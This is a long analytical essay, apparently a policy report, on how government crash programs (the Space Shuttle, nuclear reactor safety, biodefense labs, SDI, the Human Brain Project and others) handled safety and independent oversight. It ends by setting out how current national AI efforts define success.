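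Some of the cuts followed directly from NASA's decision to declare the Shuttle "operational," or ready for regular service, after only four test flights. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 lapsed because managers had intended it only for the development phase. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centers to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole Shuttle program. A safety director proposed this change and later explained that the old rules were not productive for an operational vehicle.

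An airliner typically goes through more than a thousand hours of test flights before a regulator lets it carry passengers. The Space Shuttle had no comparable threshold, so officials could announce that they had reached their goal and then cut the safety work that seemed to belong to an earlier stage.

The missing reports might have mattered a great deal. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. On the first nine flights, engineers found damage or leakage at only one O-ring in the main joints. They found some on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. Marshall's quality director told the Rogers Commission that the pattern "jumps off the page" once the figures are properly assembled, but nobody had assembled them.

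A safety check had probably made the problem worse. Technicians tested the seals by forcing gas into the joint, and they had doubled the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. At that pressure, the gas could blow holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from the burning fuel. Engineers had photographed the holes, yet a senior official at headquarters heard in 1985 that the higher pressure would reduce the damage.

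On January 27, 1986, engineers at the company that made Challenger's boosters warned NASA by teleconference that cold weather might stiffen the boosters' seals. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, and its crew of seven died.

The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. It blamed poor communication and weak management, especially at Marshall, along with a "silent" safety program. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, gives a different account, in which the engineers had studied the joints and sincerely believed they were not hazardous. If so, a larger safety staff with the same beliefs might have changed little, but a safety office that did not answer to the builders would have had more reason to ask for the trend.

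Past success also misled managers. The Shuttle had flown safely 24 times. If one flight in 100 ends in disaster, there is still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Such a record shows only that the risk is below about 12% per flight, with 95% confidence. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, put the risk at around one in 100, while some NASA managers had put it at one in 100,000. The 24 flights could not show who was right. The Shuttle had two disasters in 135 flights before it retired in 2011.

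### The date for the space station

After Challenger, NASA took commercial satellites off the Shuttle, cut the planned flight rate and set up a safety office at headquarters. The commission had wanted that office to have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, but each center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), schedule pressure and a silent safety program had both returned by 2003.

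By then the pressure came from the International Space Station, which was late and over budget. In 2001 NASA set out to regain the trust of the White House and Congress by meeting a schedule. The crucial date became February 19, 2004, when a Shuttle was due to deliver a module called Node 2 and complete the American core of the station.

The board, usually called CAIB, found that the date was realistic when managers chose it. Then technical problems grounded the fleet for a time, and by late 2002 NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. In 1985 it had struggled with nine flights in 12 months, when it had four orbiters and the flights did not have to follow a fixed order to assemble a station.

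The number of spare days before the Node 2 launch became one of the main measures of both the Shuttle and the station programs. It typically took up more than half the slides in the managers' monthly briefings to NASA's administrator. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. To win back days, managers reduced some inspections and tests, did more tasks in parallel and asked people to work through the holidays.

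NASA's original specifications said that the Shuttle's fuel tank must not shed debris. But debris struck the orbiter on every flight, and over the course of 113 missions managers came to treat it mainly as a repair problem. In October 2002 a large piece of insulating foam came off a part of the tank that had shed foam on earlier flights, and hit a booster. Managers had always classed such losses as anomalies when they noticed them, but this time they instead assigned engineers an "action" to find the cause. The deadline was set for after the next launch, then postponed until after the one that followed.

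That launch was Columbia's, on January 16, 2003. Foam from the same part of the tank struck its left wing, and on February 1 the orbiter broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts.

Senior managers told the board there had been no undue pressure, but workers in both programs disagreed, and the board sided with the workers. The evidence that the schedule changed particular decisions about foam is less direct, because NASA had been accepting foam damage for years before anyone chose the date.

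Neither view of vague goals fully explains Columbia. The program had a milestone anyone could check, flying Node 2 by February 19, and people still neglected safety to meet it. But the date mainly measured whether NASA could keep to a schedule. The board traced much of the agency's trouble to the end of the Cold War, which had removed the main political reason for human spaceflight without providing an equally strong one. Over the previous decade the Shuttle's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power, so a shortage of money may have done as much harm as the milestone.

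### Reactor safety and the breeder

The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In the 1960s it was licensing larger and larger reactors cooled by ordinary water. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts.

Until 1966 the AEC counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if emergency cooling failed. Its advisers then realized that in a large reactor the molten fuel might escape the building. Public safety therefore depended much more on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a working reactor.

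Spending on the safety of water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. President Johnson's budget office was holding down costs, and the AEC's leaders and their supporters in Congress gave priority to the breeder reactor. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, paid for breeder safety research partly by cutting safety research on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were already ordering.

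The AEC also struggled to explain why it needed the money. The budget office asked why safety research should grow when the agency was licensing so many reactors as safe. The AEC answered that many questions remained before those plants could operate, but it was reluctant to tell the public this. AI companies that release a system and then ask for more money to study its safety could be asked the same question.

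The most important experiment used a small reactor in Idaho called LOFT, in which researchers would break a pipe on purpose. They had planned to run it with nuclear fuel in 1971 but did not do so until December 1978. Money was part of the reason, but the contractor also managed the work badly, and the AEC changed the purpose of the tests partway through. Shaw added to the delay by insisting that the test reactor be built to strict quality standards, which were themselves a safety measure.

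Late in 1970 researchers ran four small-scale tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a commercial reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The apparatus differed from a real plant in several ways that could explain this, but the calculations used to license reactors had not predicted the result. A few months later the official leading the Atomic Energy Commission's review learned that the researchers had dismantled the apparatus to build a better one, that there was no money to put it back together, and that eight of the twelve people on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs.

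The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. When the story came out in May 1971, the agency quickly issued temporary rules, before its own task force had finished. One rule limited the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, but some scientists at the agency's Oak Ridge laboratory doubted that the limit was low enough.

Hearings on the rules opened in January 1972. According to *Seventies*, an unsigned history of reactor safety, the hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rules were somewhat stricter, with a limit of 2,200 degrees. During the hearings, articles in *Science* accused Shaw's division of diverting safety money to the breeder and of forbidding its researchers to speak directly with the AEC's regulatory staff.

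In 1973 the AEC's new head, Dixy Lee Ray, took the safety research away from Shaw and pushed for a large increase in its budget. Congress went further and abolished the agency. The law that President Ford signed on October 11, 1974, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate administration, and both began work on January 19, 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) gives the official history.

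The AEC's troubles are weak evidence against vague goals, since the agency neglected safety research partly because it was so eager to build a breeder reactor, which was a testable goal. The agency also had some luck, or better judgment than its critics allowed. By the end of 1982 researchers had run 43 tests at LOFT, which showed that the calculations required by the rules were quite conservative. But neither the AEC nor its critics could have known this in 1971, because the agency had let the experiment fall so far behind schedule.

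Separating the regulator from the promoter did not solve everything either. On March 28, 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water through a small leak, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. Much of the core melted, though the containment building held. The hearings had concentrated on large pipes breaking suddenly. Eighteen months before the accident, a similar plant had gone through much the same sequence at low power. An engineer at the company that designed both plants wrote a memo advising operators what to do, but it never reached Three Mile Island.

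### Biodefense laboratories

In the fall of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, and five people died. The government responded with a crash program against biological attack. Annual spending on biodefense research at the National Institutes of Health rose from around $50 million to more than $1.5 billion within about two years.

The program's goal, to protect the country from an attack by an unknown enemy using an unknown germ, is nearly impossible to test, but new laboratories are easy to count. GAO told Congress in October 2007 that the country had 15 laboratories at the highest level of containment, including at least one still in planning, compared with five before the attacks. Laboratories at the next level down were far more numerous, and nobody knew how many there were. None of the 12 federal agencies GAO surveyed was responsible for tracking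 the total, so no agency was responsible for judging the overall risk created by the expansion.

Individual laboratories had many safety rules to follow. Those holding the most dangerous germs had to register with the government, which inspected them. In 2007 the government suspended such work at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in its laboratory in 2006.

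An inspector who checks laboratories one at a time learns little about their combined risk. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year, which an inspector might reasonably accept, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 33% with 400 laboratories and 73% with 1,300. The extra laboratories might still be worthwhile if they produce vaccines and drugs that save more people than the accidents harm. Somebody would have to compare the two, but GAO was still reporting in 2013 that nobody had assessed how many laboratories the country needed.

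More laboratories also meant more people with access to dangerous germs. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could bring charges, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

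Biodefense gives the best support for the view that vague goals harm safety work. An agency with a definite task, such as developing an anthrax vaccine, could have worked out how many laboratories it needed and stopped there, but "preparedness" has no such limit. Still, several federal departments, universities, states and companies were building laboratories at once, so the total might have gone uncounted even if each had a precise goal.

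### Accidents in programs with clear goals

Britain's plutonium program had an unusually clear goal for a crash program. Two reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, made plutonium for the first British bombs. In the mid-1950s the government also wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban testing. To produce more material from the same reactors, engineers trimmed the metal casings around the fuel and loaded kinds of cartridge that the designers had not planned for.

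On October 10, 1957, workers discovered that the core of one reactor was on fire. The fire had probably started during a routine procedure to release energy stored in the graphite. They put it out the next day with water, not knowing whether the water would cause an explosion. The government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. It also withheld the inquiry's full report, partly because Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared it would discourage the Americans from sharing nuclear secrets.

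The accident would have been worse without the filters at the top of the chimneys, which caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them when construction was already under way, and colleagues had called them "Cockcroft's folly." The filters added nothing to plutonium output, which was easy to measure, so the program had them largely because Cockcroft was senior and stubborn.

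President Kennedy made safety part of Apollo's goal when he called for "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the Earth." Even so, three astronauts died in a fire on January 27, 1967, during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. It also contained a lot of nylon and other flammable material, and its hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket was unfueled.

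Kennedy's phrase "returning him safely to the Earth" seems to have protected the crew in flight, where NASA expected danger. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA stopped crewed flights for 21 months despite its end-of-decade deadline. Engineers replaced most of the flammable materials, changed the cabin air used on the pad and designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group of experts. The panel later chose to spend much of its time on general management, and the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joints, one of which failed on Challenger.

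Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, had a clear goal and an outside judge. It aimed to have 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. The government saved time by overlapping steps, paying companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose money, but nobody would receive a bad dose.

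The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether each vaccine had passed. In June 2020 it said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, and that the statistical margin of error should rule out anything below 30%. In October it added that companies should follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. This requirement made a vaccine before the November election very unlikely, and the White House had held it up, but the FDA published it anyway in a briefing for its outside advisers. Nine companies had already publicly promised not to seek approval early. Pfizer's vaccine was about 95% effective, and the FDA authorized it on December 11.

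The FDA was not entirely independent. It belonged to the same department that helped run Warp Speed, and President Trump publicly pressed it to move faster. But the agency had published its thresholds before the results came in, so officials could not have relaxed them without people noticing.

Vaccine trials could not find every danger. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its main trial, so a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 would have had only a 20% chance of appearing at all. Regulators therefore kept watching for side effects after authorization. In April 2021 they paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million people.

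### The cancer virus program

Open-ended programs do not always neglect safety. The National Cancer Institute's search for human cancer viruses did a great deal to create modern biosafety, the practices and equipment that keep germs inside a laboratory. The search began in 1964 with leukemia and grew to cover other cancers. Nobody knew whether the viruses existed, and the program ran until the late 1970s without finding what its planners had expected.

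The institute set up an office to study hazards, trained laboratory workers and paid for better safety cabinets. In 1974 it published safety standards that sorted tumor viruses into three risk classes and set precautions for each. Emmett Barkley, who ran the hazards office, then helped write the containment rules for genetic engineering that the National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. In 1984 he was an editor of the government's first general manual of laboratory biosafety. Much of the knowledge behind this work came from the Army's biological weapons laboratories, whose staff had spent decades learning how to avoid infection.

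Several things seem to have made the difference. The program's central idea was that viruses cause cancer in people, so anyone who believed it had to accept that the samples might be deadly. The people at risk were the researchers themselves, and a cancer might take 20 years to appear, so they could not be reassured by a few years without illness. The institute also paid for much of the work through contracts, which let it set conditions.

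Safety also helped the research. In the new cabinets, a curtain of filtered air kept viruses away from the scientist and kept dust and stray microbes out of the cell cultures, so a laboratory that skimped on cabinets risked ruining its own experiments. The Shuttle's managers did not have this incentive, because an extra inspection usually took a day and gave them nothing they could report.

### Endpoints and judges

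One explanation for most of these cases is that safety work survives when safety is part of the endpoint or has its own judge. The table sorts the programs on that basis. Its entries are judgments made knowing the outcomes.

| Program | Testable goal | Safety in the endpoint | Independent safety judge | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle to 1986 | no | in words only | no | shrinking safety staff, Challenger |
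| Shuttle, 2001–03 | a date | no | no | reduced inspections, Columbia |
| AEC, 1966–74 | mostly | no | no | delayed research, suppressed results |
| Biodefense from 2001 | no | no | for single laboratories | unmeasured total risk |
| Windscale | yes | no | no | fire |
| Apollo | yes | for the flight | advisory, after 1967 | fire, then redesign |
| Warp Speed | yes | yes | yes | vaccines that met published thresholds |
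| Cancer virus program | no | no | no | new safety standards |

Whether the goal was testable does little to predict how safety fared. The other two columns are better predictors, but only Warp Speed has a full "yes" in both, and the virus program did well without a full "yes" in either. Accidents also depend partly on chance. If NASA had launched Challenger on a warm day in 1986, with the same staff and the same faulty joints, the shuttle would probably have returned safely.

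Comparing a program with itself at different times avoids some of these problems. NASA took safety much more seriously right after each of two disasters, when the country was watching, but the effort later faded. Funding for reactor safety research rose sharply within about two years after the AEC's critics forced hearings. In both cases, outside scrutiny changed while the goals stayed the same.

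Including safety in the endpoint evidently takes more than declaring it a goal. In May 1982 NASA's administrator told senators that safety was a primary objective of the Shuttle, along with controlling costs, but the measure NASA reported and defended was the number of flights. An endpoint that includes safety also gives almost no warning, since a dangerous program can look perfect for years. Managers needed an intermediate test, and they had two good ones. The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings, and the specifications allowed no debris from the tank. The Shuttle failed both tests repeatedly before anyone died. The managers who decided what a failure meant were also responsible for the schedule, and each time they concluded that the Shuttle could fly.

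Three cases suggest that a separate judge of safety needs both the power to refuse and independence from the people running the program. The Atomic Energy Commission's expert advisory committee raised the question of melting reactor fuel in 1966, but it could only advise, and it agreed to withhold a strongly worded letter at the commissioners' request. The commission's regulatory staff could refuse a license but worked for those same commissioners. The FDA could refuse to authorize a vaccine, and nobody in Operation Warp Speed could overrule it.

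A vague goal can make it difficult to appoint someone to judge safety. The FDA had a product to examine and decades of experience with vaccine trials, but a program that is still exploring may have no product for years, and people may disagree about what could go wrong with it. The virus program dealt with this by regulating how the work was done, specifying how to handle each class of virus whatever the research might find.

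Relying on judges also has drawbacks. The public blames a regulator much more readily for an accident it allowed than for harm caused by waiting. Pfizer applied for authorization of its Covid-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020, and the FDA took three weeks to grant it, while the disease was killing around 2,000 Americans a day. Critics argued that the agency should have moved in days. The FDA's defenders replied that many people were already hesitant about the vaccine, and that more of them would have refused it if the review had looked rushed.

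## Who checks the program, and how it ends

When a rocket explodes on the launch pad, its sponsor finds out the same day. In a program without an agreed test, the sponsor usually learns of trouble only if somebody inside reports it and every manager above that person passes the report on. Suppose four managers stand between an engineer and the sponsor, and each has an 80% chance of passing on a serious doubt. Only 41% of doubts will reach the sponsor. If the sponsor initially put the chance of a serious problem at 50%, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to 37%.

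### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s, physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were trying to build a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which would fire X-rays at Soviet missiles an instant before the blast destroyed the device. They tested the idea with underground nuclear explosions. The results were secret, so few outsiders could check the laboratory's claims.

On December 22, 1983, Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, wrote to President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later, Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the program, drafted a correction. He wanted to call the agreement "qualitative" and to explain that engineering had to wait for further experiments. The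 laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff did not send it. Batzel later said that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller was a "technical optimist."

Congress's auditors reviewed the dispute in GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) and found that the scientists had no agreed number separating "quantitative" from "qualitative" agreement. In January 1984 Woodruff himself sent officials, including Keyworth, a memorandum describing two of the three results as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He added that nobody could yet say whether a weapon was feasible.

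Teller's letters of December 1984 made bolder claims, this time for Super-Excalibur, a new design that existed mainly as calculations and had never had a nuclear test. He told Paul Nitze, the arms negotiator, that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles if they launched within its view. Woodruff drafted another correction, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it, this time because it discussed budgets. Woodruff instead briefed Nitze for about two hours, but left nothing in writing. He never got to present his views to the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, who had received a similar letter from Teller.

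Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985 and later filed a grievance. GAO compared the statements he objected to with the laboratory's official ones and found that most were similar, and that some of the official statements were Woodruff's own. Livermore scientists disagreed about how accurate the statements were. The Department of Energy's two investigators were a former head of Livermore and the president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory. They concluded that Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. The officials who heard Teller and Wood said they had not felt misled.

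GAO's comparison could show only that Teller was not far out of line with the laboratory, because the auditors took the official statements as their standard and did not judge whether either side was correct. GAO (1986) had already reported that the program had many unresolved issues and that Livermore's own scientists had questioned some of the test data. Wood's 1985 briefing to the director of the CIA relied partly on results that the laboratory later found to be wrong. A congressman asked GAO to retract its 1988 report as biased, but the agency stood by it, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. The X-ray laser never became a weapon.

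### Software that nobody could try out

David Parnas, a computer scientist, raised a doubt about missile defense that no flight test could settle. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research in general. On June 28, 1985, he resigned from a panel that advised the SDI office on the computers needed to manage a battle. He was the first scientist hired by that office known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*.

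*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with the difference between software and other engineering. A slightly heavier load makes a bridge bend slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and trust the bridge with loads in between. A program can work in one case and fail in the next. If its behavior depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions, they can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, and a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Programmers therefore find many errors only when people use the software. Parnas described programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

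A missile shield's software would have to work the first time, while the attack was destroying some of its computers, against warheads and decoys that the enemy might have altered that day. The battle would end before programmers could fix any faults. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the system.

The rest of the panel answered that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The panel agreed that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. But nobody had tested a full-scale American nuclear attack either, and planners trusted the missiles because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about 80% of a large force to do so. The panel thought planners could trust a defense in a similar way if its parts depended little on one another. It estimated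 that close coordination would improve performance by only about 20% in some cases, and advised giving up much of that coordination so that tests of small parts would predict the behavior of the whole.

This reply assumes that interceptors fail independently. Suppose 1,000 interceptors each have an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, the number that work will almost always be between 760 and 840. If instead the only risk is a shared software error with a 20% chance of disabling them all in a mass attack, the average is still 800, but there is a one-in-five chance of having no defense. Tests of one interceptor at a time could miss such an error, and an enemy would be looking for a weakness that all the interceptors shared.

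The two sides also had different goals. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The panel did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, and thought a later system could succeed by leaving Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would work. Both could therefore have been right. Parnas complained that every member of the panel stood to profit if the program continued, which is a reason to examine the panel's reply closely but does not refute it.

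The program later moved toward the panel's advice with Brilliant Pebbles, whose interceptors could each operate alone. But oversight of the program weakened. The Defense Acquisition Board, the Pentagon committee that reviews major weapons, was supposed to examine SDI every year. According to GAO, the board canceled its 1989 review, partly because the Pentagon was reconsidering how much oversight the program needed. Three months after the review was due, the program adopted Brilliant Pebbles without the board's approval.

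### The Zinder committee

Outside scientists had more success with the National Cancer Institute's search for cancer viruses. Biologists had complained for years about how the program distributed its money. In 1973 the National Cancer Advisory Board appointed a nine-member committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder, which reported in March 1974.

The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarizes the committee's findings. Members of the groups that reviewed contracts generally held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors had often sat on the committees reviewing their own contracts. The program spent $42 million a year on 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each, compared with $70,000 for the institute's ordinary virus research grants. The committee attributed part of the trouble to the program's targets, which had become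 "fuzzy" since 1964 while its money kept growing, so that the program seemed to be "an end in itself, its existence justifying its further existence."

Zinder's committee did not want to close the program. It thought viruses probably caused some human cancers and considered the spending appropriate. But it wanted the institute to end every existing contract over three years, open the money to competition and give outsiders a majority in the review groups.

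The institute replied in June 1974, in a document excerpted by the Cancer History Project (1974). It defended the program largely by counting people and publications. The contracts supported 2,290 people, whose work had led to 1,183 publications in one year. The institute also said that 14 reviewers voted on each project by secret ballot, and that the law required contracts for work the government specified. It denied ever having expected a quick solution, a claim that was hard to check because nobody had set a date. But it agreed to create an advisory committee of scientists from outside the program, and a pool of 60 reviewers with outsiders in the majority at every meeting.

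The board had already adopted Zinder's recommendations as its policy and appointed four of its members to monitor them. When their chairman, Harold Amos, said it was too soon to judge the changes, the board asked the four to continue monitoring for at least another year. This was much better oversight than the nuclear-powered aircraft program had received, since most of its reviewers visited briefly and disbanded.

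Zinder's committee could judge whether the contract reviews were fair without knowing whether viruses caused cancer in people. Reviewers can judge fairness this way in almost any program, but a fair and competitive search may still be looking for the wrong thing. A search for a virus also never produces a result that counts as failure, because the virus might still be found later.

### The Human Brain Project

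Critics of the Human Brain Project got more than procedural changes. The European Union launched the project in 2013 with an announced budget of €1 billion over ten years. Its best-known leader was Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne. The project aimed to build a shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain."

In 2014 the leaders of the Human Brain Project dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of abilities such as memory and perception, from its next phase. According to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, many neuroscientists thought this would turn the project into computer science. Frégnac and Laurent, in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, asked for clearer goals and more open management. An open letter that July quickly gathered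 more than 800 signatures. The signatories threatened to boycott partner projects that were supposed to raise about half of the total funding. Woodruff and Parnas had no comparable leverage, since SDI could continue without them.

The Human Brain Project agreed to mediation. All but two of the 27 mediators agreed with the critics almost point by point, Scientific American reported. In March 2015 the mediators criticized how much power a few leading scientists held and called for breaking the planned simulation into smaller parts (Bio-IT World, *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project*, 2015). The project's board had voted in February to disband its three-person executive committee (Physics Today, *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*, 2015). The mediators also found that money was getting tighter as the scientific goals widened, Research Professional News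 reported.

The project then chose fewer priorities, brought cognitive neuroscience back and put much of its effort into EBRAINS, an online platform offering brain maps, data and simulation tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million.

The European Commission appointed five experts to assess the results of the Human Brain Project. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) reported in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* that the project produced more than 3,000 publications and one of the most detailed atlases of the human brain. It exceeded its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators, particularly those that counted institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. The evaluators admitted that the usage figures might be biased because they did not separate people who had logged in only once.

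The evaluators described the project's specific objective as developing the infrastructure, and by that standard it did well. In their history of the project, they mentioned its original ambition to emulate the brain, but they did not score the results against it. All five had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and the interviews they listed were with people inside it. They therefore knew the work in detail, but a harsh verdict would have reflected badly on their own earlier advice.

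Narrowing the aims was probably the right decision, since the mediators had asked for concrete objectives that the project could achieve in the time available. But a sponsor that judges a project only by its revised aims will learn little about whether the original aims were realistic.

### The Pentagon's test office

Temporary committees exist only when someone appoints them, but the Pentagon also has a permanent office that checks its weapons, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 because the armed services were largely judging the weapons they wanted to buy. The office approves test plans for major weapons, observes the tests and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Approving the plans before testing makes it harder for a program to redefine success later.

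In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using contractors, who did much of its analysis. He said an internal review had found redundant work not required by law, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year and help weapons reach the troops faster. This argument has some merit, because the services run their own operational tests and a further review takes time.

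Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee critical programs. CNN reported that the order came after officials grew concerned about the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome. Hegseth did not give that concern as a reason. The services' own testers are a weaker check because they work for the organizations buying the weapons.

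The savings would come to about $3 billion over ten years, less than 2% of the $185 billion that Golden Dome's manager expects that program alone to cost. The office could easily pay for itself by preventing one large mistake in that time. Congress made its director fairly independent, but a defense secretary could still halve the staff with a memorandum.

### Ways of ending

Programs without an agreed test seldom end with an announcement that they failed. Officials more often rename them, absorb them into ordinary work or narrow their aims:

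| Ending | Example | What led to it | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Antares fusion laser, 1985 | a physical obstacle | it stopped |
| Renaming | Strategic Defense Initiative, 1993 | the Soviet collapse and a new administration | it continued with new priorities |
| Absorption | cancer virus program, late 1970s | criticism and a disappointing search | it continued through ordinary research funding |
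| Narrowing | Human Brain Project, from 2015 | a threatened boycott | it became mainly a research platform |

Antares, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows that a program can end easily when scientists agree on the evidence. In laser fusion, the fuel has to stay cool while the laser compresses it, but according to GAO's *Nuclear Science* (1990), the laser's long wavelength generated electrons that heated the fuel too early. The Department of Energy and the laboratory both concluded that overcoming this would take an impractical and expensive laser, so the department ended the program. It could do so without giving up on laser fusion because other laboratories were working with shorter wavelengths.

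In May 1993 the defense secretary, Les Aspin, announced "the end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the SDI office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. Its first priority became protecting troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. According to GAO, the administration asked for $3.8 billion for the following year, the same amount Congress had provided for 1993. The new name reflected a real change in mission, since the Soviet threat had gone. But nobody had to say whether the original shield would have worked. Congress had given the office an average of 29% less than it requested, so its defenders could argue that the country had never fully funded the planned program. Because nobody had settled whether the shield would have worked, it was easier for another president to promise a complete one in 2025.

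A program with a clear goal can end in the same ways. The government handed the Manhattan Project's work to the Atomic Energy Commission at the start of 1947, and NASA canceled the last three planned Apollo landings. But anyone could see that both programs had already met their goals.

### Can spin-offs justify a program?

A program's defenders often point to its useful byproducts. The renamed missile defense office expected its technology to have led to 97 commercial products by the end of 1993, including software that helps engineers keep computer chips cool. The government had spent $30.4 billion, or about $313 million per product. The count does not show how valuable the products were or whether companies would have developed them anyway.

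Parnas had objected to this kind of justification in 1985, after several people told him that SDI's software could not be built but that the program should continue because it might fund good research. He answered that good research would have uses far beyond missile defense, so teams of scientists and engineers should choose and manage it as part of an ordinary research program. He thought the SDI office was too involved in promoting the shield to judge the quality of the work.

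It is also hard to tell what a program caused. Pipa and colleagues credit the Human Brain Project with creating 12 start-ups, but their table lists two of these as only "key users" of a tool. They also describe a technology for detecting consciousness in coma patients as an important innovation stemming from the project, but the American patent they list for it dates from mid-2013, a few months before the project began. The project may well have helped develop the technology, but the original invention came before it. The claim that the project's brain models can improve epilepsy surgery is easier to assess, because researchers were testing it in a clinical trial.

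The cancer virus program has the best case for having been worthwhile. Baker argues in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that it helped lay the foundations of molecular biology and prepared scientists to study AIDS. Its contracts paid for cell cultures, viruses and antibodies that researchers could not otherwise get in sufficient quantity or quality. Baker was a former director of the institute, so he was not a neutral judge. But Zinder's committee, which was very critical of the program, also praised this work in 1974, years before AIDS was known. It said that much of the program's development and testing work was necessary but could never have won ordinary grants.

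Such testimony is much stronger evidence than a list compiled after a program has ended, because the critics identified a specific benefit early and explained why other funding would not have provided it. But they did not show that the whole program was worth its cost. A smaller program that supplied materials to every qualified scientist might have produced much of the same benefit, and the committee complained that scientists outside the program had sometimes been unable to get the materials.

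## National AI efforts today and how they define success

The people running today's national AI programs can still decide what will count as success before the results come in. The main American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In October 2026 he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to keep the United States ahead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a crash program to be the first to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). China's government has set targets for how widely people and companies use AI.

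| Effort | Goal | Measure | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering | none agreed, several indicators | about 2035 | over $5 billion announced |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | lead the world in "Super Intelligence" | none announced | none announced | none announced |
| Commission's AGI program (US, proposed) | be first to acquire AGI | none | none | multiyear contracts, no total |
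| AI Plus (China) | spread AI through the economy | share of use | 70% by 2027, 90% by 2030 | no single budget |

### The doubling goal

In *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump called for a national effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one platform, and to use it on at least 20 national challenges.

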